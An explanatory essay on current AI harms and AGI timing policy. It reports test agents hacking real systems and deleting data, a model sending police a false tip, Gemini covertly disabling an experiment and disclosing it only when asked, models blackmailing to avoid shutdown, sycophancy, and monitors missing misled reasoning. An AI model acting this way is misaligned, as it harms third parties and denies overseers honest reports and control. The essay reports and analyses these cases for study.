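From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a program to pick out benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. The program had learned from past claims and gave each new one a risk score, partly based on whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official wasn't told why a claim had scored highly.

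Officials, not the program, demanded the money, often reclaiming a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake such as a missing signature. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused many of them a repayment plan. The highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of data on nationality.

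The software was only partly to blame. Officials found many of the families in other ways, such as by investigating entire childcare agencies, and the repayment rules would have been just as harsh with a fairer score. But the program made foreign parents more likely to face those rules. It also worked slowly enough for people to correct it, yet they didn't for years. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers can't see the reasons for a decision, or if the rules they apply are unjust.

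### Agents that left their tests

Knight's software repeated one instruction, and the Dutch program only produced a score. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it can do harm in ways its developers never considered.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. One of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models at both companies seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own. OpenAI agents broke into other websites, including some run by the Australian government, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In September OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning"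 behaviour.

Anthropic has described four incidents, all in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. In each exercise, Claude had to retrieve a secret from a target machine as part of a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

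| Model | What it did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model realised the system was real and stopped |
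| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |

None of the organisations affected by the first three incidents to be disclosed had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them, Fortune (2026) reported.

In July Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had said. Its researchers had shown the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. They had also restarted the run from various points with stronger hints that the target was real.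 Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favours whatever lets the task continue.

To find out how common such incidents are, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found incidents in six runs, or about one in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. But the average rate is a poor guide to what a model does in unusual conditions. When the researchers built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

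Anthropic notified the victims, tightened its requirements for test partners and gave METR access to investigate independently. It also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated.

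Claude did not try to hide what it had done in these four incidents, but other agents have tried to hide their actions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and some deception. The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't include the times they behaved well.

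### A false tip and twenty visa applications

An agent can cause trouble without hacking anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server or accessed data behind a paywall.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions had forbidden Claude to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was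 only producing sample text and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. The department called the delay unacceptable. If the form had forwarded the tip as intended, detectives could have spent those ten weeks looking for a nonexistent witness.

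Another test model submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The White House then announced that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm, but specified no penalty for companies that don't.

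*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the access these mistakes depended on, but it doesn't make the model better at judging when to stop. Most customers can't do the same, because they use agents to act on real websites. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the earlier break-ins as soon as December 2026.

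### Poor work that looks honest

An agent can also do harm by secretly spoiling its work. Anthropic's researchers found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a simulated AI laboratory, objected to an experiment and altered it so that it no longer tested anything. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Other models also made unauthorised changes but disclosed them.

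A hidden change can leave researchers with a false result, and a team that trusted it might abandon a good safety method. If the AI had openly refused, the researchers would have lost an experiment, but they would have known about it.

Reduced effort would be even harder to detect. Suppose an agent normally finishes eight tasks in ten, but only six in ten when it objects to the purpose of the work. Each failure would look ordinary, so the developer could find the gap only by giving the agent the same tasks with different stated purposes and comparing the results.

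### Why teams of agents might check less

Companies increasingly run several AI agents together, and these agents might fail to catch one another's mistakes. Groups of people often fail in this way because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person may leave a problem to the others because any of them could deal with it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané found that 85% of students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure reported it before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Anthropic's four incidents can't show whether AI agents behave similarly, because each agent was working alone.

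An invented example shows how this can cancel out the benefit of having more agents. Suppose an agent working alone checks a risky step 90% of the time, so it misses 10% of them. In a team of five, each agent checks only 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them checks is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

The team has five chances to catch the problem and still misses it more often. It would do even worse if the agents tended to skip the same checks, as copies of one model probably would.

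Srinivasan and colleagues tried group chats and had the agents criticise each other's work, but this didn't reliably solve the problem. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) found a related problem in simulations of four settings with shared resources. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody, so an agent can serve its user faithfully and still contribute to a bad result for the group.

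### Chatbots and people in distress

A chatbot with no tools can still harm the person talking to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. Users' approval was a badly stated goal of the kind Wiener described, because people often approve of answers that agree with them even when those answers are bad for them.

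Many users are vulnerable. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week.

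Those figures count people in danger who talk to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the danger. With so many users, some will die by suicide soon after using a chatbot even if it has no effect on them. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year. If a chatbot raised or lowered that rate by 5%, it would cause or prevent about 3,600 deaths a year, but researchers couldn't detect the effect from the total alone.

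In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors before he started using it.

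Both sides' figures could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer another time. The messages are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. In another case, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025 but did not decide whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a ruling on what caused his death.

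Cause is hard to establish from surveys for a different reason. If people who use chatbots as friends report more loneliness than others, the chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have been more likely to turn to chatbots.

An experiment can establish the effects only of what the researchers assign at random. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text or one of two voices, and a type of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the participants chose how long to spend, so the experiment doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness.

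The effect probably depends on the design of the chatbot. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to use it or to wait. Among the users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting group. Researchers supervised the conversations, which nobody does for most people who confide in a general chatbot.

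General chatbots have improved as well. OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable responses from 77% to 91% in a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, but the company knew of situations in which its chatbot still responded badly.

### Fewer crashes and a closed freeway

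Automation can also prevent harm, and driverless cars are probably the best-measured example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

In November several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

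The two findings are compatible. An incident without injuries doesn't affect a count of injury crashes, and closures are rare enough to make little difference to an average over millions of miles. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but they make them independently. Waymo's cars share software, so if one misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it the same way. The average is the better guide for a passenger choosing how to get home, but a regulator also has to consider what happens when every car in a city makes the same mistake at once.

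Newer AI models likewise misbehave less in several tests. In the simulated exercise where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In another test, models could use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security (November 2026).

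Part of such an improvement may come from models recognising the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That doesn't prove that the model would behave worse outside evaluations.

A model can also pass one test and fail in a situation that the test didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on an earlier problem, in which models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards pass that test. But Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false murder tip when it faced no threat of shutdown and had nothing to gain.

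## Does an unknown arrival date reduce the risk today?

The poor record of AGI forecasts can sound reassuring. If nobody knows when AGI will arrive, perhaps there is nothing definite to worry about yet. The argument against this view has four premises:

1. Nobody can date AGI precisely enough to be useful.
2. The lack of a date isn't evidence that AGI is far away.
3. Harm depends on a system's ability, its access to tools and targets, a harmful aim or an error, and weak safeguards. None of these requires AGI.
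4. In some fields, current systems already meet all these conditions.

If the premises are true, AI poses a risk today whenever AGI arrives.

The conclusion that current AI can be dangerous depends only on the harm it can do. If everyone learned tomorrow that AGI would arrive in 2090, the organisations that lost data to AI-assisted hackers in 2026 would be no safer, because the harm a system can do now doesn't depend on when a different system will exist. There is already direct evidence of what current models can do, so there is no need to infer from a distant date that they are weak.

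The premises about dates matter for a separate question, which is whether to start preparing for AGI. People often run together three conclusions that need different support:

| Conclusion | Premises from the list | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI does harm | Harm doesn't require AGI; current systems meet the conditions | None |
| AI short of AGI could do catastrophic harm | Harm doesn't require AGI | Ability in one field can do damage on a vast scale; defences fail at that scale |
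| Preparation for AGI should start now | Nobody can date AGI; the lack of a date doesn't mean it is far away | AGI would be dangerous without preparation; preparation takes years; work done now would help enough to justify its cost |

Someone can therefore accept that criminals use AI to steal data and still think that preparing for AGI now is a waste of money.

### What the lack of a date shows

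Some decisions need a more precise date than others. Assuming AGI arrives this century, LEAP's experts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Metaculus users, as of February 2026, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both two years later than a year earlier. These forecasts are enough to reject a confident claim that AGI can't arrive before 2060, but a government can't use them to determine whether AGI will arrive during its next five-year plan. Some individual forecasters give much narrower ranges, but nobody has a tested way of choosing which of them to believe.

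Yudkowsky, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), argues that people can rarely predict the timing of a major technology more than a year or two ahead. He describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. One suggested a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. Another suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

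Yudkowsky concludes that the panel's confidence about AGI didn't come from any model of future progress. The story is suggestive, but the panel could have answered "AGI" and been right. A person can be unsure what researchers will achieve in two years and still be fairly sure they won't achieve something far harder.

His argument that ignorance isn't evidence of a late date is stronger. Researchers who don't see how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling says little about which is true. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts would fail to agree on a date 90% of the time if AGI were that close, and 99% of the time if it were further away. After learning that the experts disagree, the reader should put the chance at

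(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 18.5%

The disagreement barely changes the forecast. By the same reasoning, it gives no support to anyone who thinks AGI is close.

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that when Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. His warning was worth acting on without a date. But physicists had by then split uranium and could explain how a chain reaction would release its energy. Accounts of how AGI would cause a catastrophe are much more speculative, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat the danger as already known.

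### How much harm is possible without AGI

Hacking, fraud and software accidents don't require AGI, but other harms might require something close to it. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The break-ins by test agents later that year were serious but fell well short of loss of control. The premise should therefore be only that many serious harms don't require AGI, which is enough to show that current AI can be dangerous.

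The evidence that current systems meet the conditions for harm also varies by field. Bengio and colleagues describe it as robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity. For other risks, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The thefts of 2026 have further strengthened the evidence on hacking. In biology, nobody has run a large laboratory trial with the newest models.

Catastrophic harm is harder to establish. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of its 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labour. The argument is logically sound because those thresholds cover every task or occupation, while an engineered pandemic would require only a few. It shows that a catastrophe is possible without AGI, but not how likely one is.

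The best evidence of scale comes from software. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws on its own, some of them decades old. So a model well short of AGI can find weaknesses in software that many people depend on. A catastrophe would also require defences to fail almost everywhere at once, which has not happened. The PHP flaws exposed a large share of the world's websites, but the known damage was small.

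AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that it didn't start. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways in which existing kinds of AI could worsen known threats to humanity. It acknowledges that AI could also help people deal with those threats and doesn't estimate the net effect, so it gives reasons to investigate but doesn't show that AI makes a catastrophe more likely overall.

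### Asteroids and a 13-year programme

The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive:

latest safe start = arrival date − preparation time

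If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem. Russell has also imagined aliens emailing humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. In the version in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, they get an automatic out-of-office reply.

The asteroid comparison makes the case look easier than it is, because astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and that its impact would be terrible. AGI may not arrive this century, and it may not be dangerous. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, but 68% thought HLMI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Researchers who give inconsistent dates for AGI may be no better at estimating its dangers, so the 5% is very rough. Still, 70% of those surveyed wanted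 research on reducing AI's risks to have higher priority, so the concern extends beyond a few activists.

LEAP's forecasts can illustrate the risk of starting late. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for LEAP's experts imply an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Suppose that preparing for AGI takes 13 years. If work starts in 2026, it finishes in 2039, and there is about a 20% chance that AGI comes first. If it starts in 2035, it finishes in 2048. LEAP has no figure for that year, but a straight line between 2039 and 2050 gives

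20% + (9/11) × 20% ≈ 36%

The same method works for other lengths of preparation:

| Preparation takes | Chance AGI comes first, starting in 2026 | Chance AGI comes first, starting in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Under 20% | 20% |
| 13 years | 20% | 36% |
| 24 years | 40% | 52% |

A four-year programme that starts in 2035 does as well as a 13-year programme that starts now, so someone who wants to wait could reasonably argue that preparation will be quick.

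The example assumes that preparation takes equally long whenever it starts, has no value until it is complete, and doesn't affect when AGI arrives. One reason to wait is that later researchers would probably have better tools and a clearer idea of what AGI will look like. But starting now would probably help even if the preparation weren't finished in time. The calculation also relies on combined medians, and on forecasts of when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be after it arrives.

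### What early action costs

Starting the 13-year programme in 2026 instead of 2035 lowers the chance of being caught unprepared by about 16 percentage points. To decide whether that is worth the money, a government would also need to know how much damage preparation could prevent and whether work done this early would be any use. Suppose that being ready would avert $1 trillion of damage and that early work has a 10% chance of proving useful. The earlier start is then worth

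0.16 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $16 billion

If early work has a 0.1% chance of being useful, the figure falls to $160 million. People who agree on when AGI will arrive could still differ by a factor of 100 on how much to spend now.

Some critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, raised this objection in an article that *New article from Oren Etzioni* discusses. If the value of every future human life replaced the $1 trillion, the calculation could justify almost any expense. Sarma and colleagues agree that people can defend any extra safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

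A 16-point difference isn't tiny, so the objection doesn't apply to AGI's arrival. It does apply when someone multiplies a vast harm by a made-up chance that a particular project would prevent it. Comparing the project with other ways of reducing the same risk is a good check, because the vast harm is then on both sides and the comparison depends on which option would reduce the risk more for the same money.

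Laws have drawbacks that research doesn't. Sarma and colleagues list several, including compliance costs that large companies can afford more easily than start-ups, obstacles to open-source development, and limits on AI tools that defenders need. Some of these drawbacks can't be measured, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

Early rules can also fit the wrong technology. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from training after the initial stage and from using more computing power when a model runs. A rule that counted only the computing power used in initial training would miss much of that progress. They call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may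 leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Waiting for a clear sign

*New article from Oren Etzioni* argues that waiting until AGI is obviously near resolves this dilemma only if enough time remains between the warning signs and AGI. The article responds to Etzioni's proposal to watch for "canaries", achievements that would serve as early warnings.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would agree on what counts as a warning. He describes a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is usually weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when they hear one because nobody will think them foolish for doing so. He expects the signs of AGI to be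 more like smoke, so people could still dispute them until AGI arrives.

Besides fearing embarrassment, the students may have wrongly taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. But Yudkowsky's prediction that disagreement would continue has held up so far. In 2026, LEAP's experts expected AGI around the middle of the century, while other forecasters expected AI to outperform the best AI researchers in 2027.

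He was less accurate about what people would be willing to say. He thought it would become acceptable to suggest that AGI was ten years away only when the signs were blatant and AGI was very close. By April 2025, the heads of three leading companies had predicted it within five years. Either AGI is now very close or people needed less evidence than he expected. Anthropic also delayed a training run in November 2026 without any general agreement on when AGI would arrive, so some people do act before there is an alarm that everyone accepts.

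Repeated warnings may make people stop listening. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years, assuming it hasn't arrived already. The chance that all five years pass without it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

An honest forecaster will therefore probably seem to have raised five false alarms. Publishing the probabilities lets others grade the warnings fairly, though many people will remember only that nothing happened. Warnings about what a current model can do carry less of this risk, because other researchers can check them immediately. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that people also obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If that is right, officials who have rehearsed a response may act on an uncertain warning even after several false ones.

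Yudkowsky argues that people who would rather start work on AI safety later should be able to say what work should begin, and how long before AGI. Without such a schedule, they may keep saying "later" every year. He suggests that they spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best approach they can think of, and that they publish it.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harm?

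In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. A committee of Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears about human survival mustn't distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee said it couldn't rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

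In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity distracts people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

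Headlines about threats to humanity raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. But this drop was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't appear in their larger third experiment.

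The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They can't show the effects of years of such coverage, or how ministers and funders divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

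The objection is stronger for budgets than for public opinion, because people can worry about both risks at once, while staff time has to be divided between them. If an agency with ten inspectors assigns four to AGI, only six remain to check systems like the one that scored Dutch benefit claims. The objection is weakest for work that helps with both problems, such as incident reporting and independent model testing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about present risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

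### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the idea, which underlies many warnings, that AI is something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate a technology's invention from its wide adoption, which, according to a review in Jotwell, they consider still distant for generative AI.

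This objection is strong against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment but weaker against concerns about misuse, because misuse can do harm without wide adoption. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out, while the hospital it attacks may take months to approve a defensive tool. Attackers still face practical obstacles, so a model's ability to find security flaws doesn't translate directly into damage.

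Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can do serious harm, and mostly dispute how to respond. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

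Their more recent statements allow for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the obstacles that slow AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change.

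The remaining disagreement with people who fear a sudden change is partly about how much warning there would be. Governments could watch for self-improvement and respond to it if it would take years to affect the world, but they would need a response ready beforehand if it would take months.

### Policies that don't need a date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on AGI's timing:

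| Policy | When to act | How much AGI's date matters |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing capacity, tracking of AI progress, international forums | Now | Very little |
| Support for research, skills and computing infrastructure | Continuously | Very little |
| Protection against dangerous abilities | When tests show the ability, before release | Somewhat; plan for the earlier plausible dates |
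| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or lower wages appear | Considerably; waiting assumes gradual change |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | If AGI is probably close | A great deal |

A government that trains people to test AI systems will benefit whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, because they can test current models. Continuous support for AI research is more debatable. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for American policymakers and want the United States to keep its lead, but money for AI research could also bring AGI closer. Someone who thinks society needs more time to prepare may not consider such support safe on every timeline.

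A rule about dangerous abilities can depend on a test instead of a date. For example, it might require a developer to have specified protections in place before releasing a model that can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such commitments remain voluntary. If the ability never appears, such a rule never takes effect, which avoids much of the burden of acting too early.

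Economic policy can respond more slowly, but governments still have to prepare in advance. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance can take years to legislate and set up, so a government that starts after the job losses begin may leave workers without help when they need it most.

### Tests that come late or give unclear answers

Rules based on tests work only if the results arrive in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 80 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If testing takes three months and building safeguards takes another six, the best models will improve in those nine months by a factor of

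2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

The rule would therefore have to take effect at about 17 hours. With a doubling time of eight months, it could wait until about 37 hours. Whoever sets the rule doesn't need a date for AGI, but they do need an estimate of how fast AI is improving and a test that works at the chosen level. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A test before public release may also come too late, because a developer can use a model internally for months beforehand. The agents that attacked real companies in 2026 did so while they were being tested.

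Unclear test results are just as much of a problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. Models that recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them make this worse. One solution is to require protections unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold. Several companies, including Anthropic, took this approach voluntarily in 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons. It protects people while the evidence is poor, but it also restricts some harmless models.

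Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such thresholds automatically set off a major response. AI systems had already passed professional exams and other supposed milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute their significance once a system crosses them. The triggers Sarma and colleagues recommend, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, are meant only to make governments reconsider their assumptions.

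The University of Maryland reports that in early May 2026 the US administration responded to Mythos Preview by calling in the heads of leading AI companies and proposing mandatory vetting before release, modelled on the approval of new drugs. By then the model already existed. A vetting system takes time to design and staff, so it would have been more useful if the government had prepared it before knowing which model would need it.

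### Decisions that still need a date

Some choices depend heavily on when AGI will arrive. A 13-year programme that starts in 2026 has about an 80% chance of finishing before AGI by LEAP's figures, but less than a 50% chance by the Metaculus forecast, which uses a different definition of AGI and has a median date of 2033. A government that believes LEAP could reasonably put most of its money into the long programme, while one that believes Metaculus should put more into measures that would help within two or three years, even if they are less thorough. Sarma and colleagues likewise advise starting at once with whatever can be done quickly, since many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time if AGI arrived before 2030.

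The date also affects how long a delay is justified. Pausing the development of stronger models means losing revenue straight away and delaying medical or scientific benefits. An extra six months could be very valuable if AGI is two years away and safety researchers are short of time, but if it is forty years away, the same pause would probably achieve little that the researchers couldn't achieve anyway.
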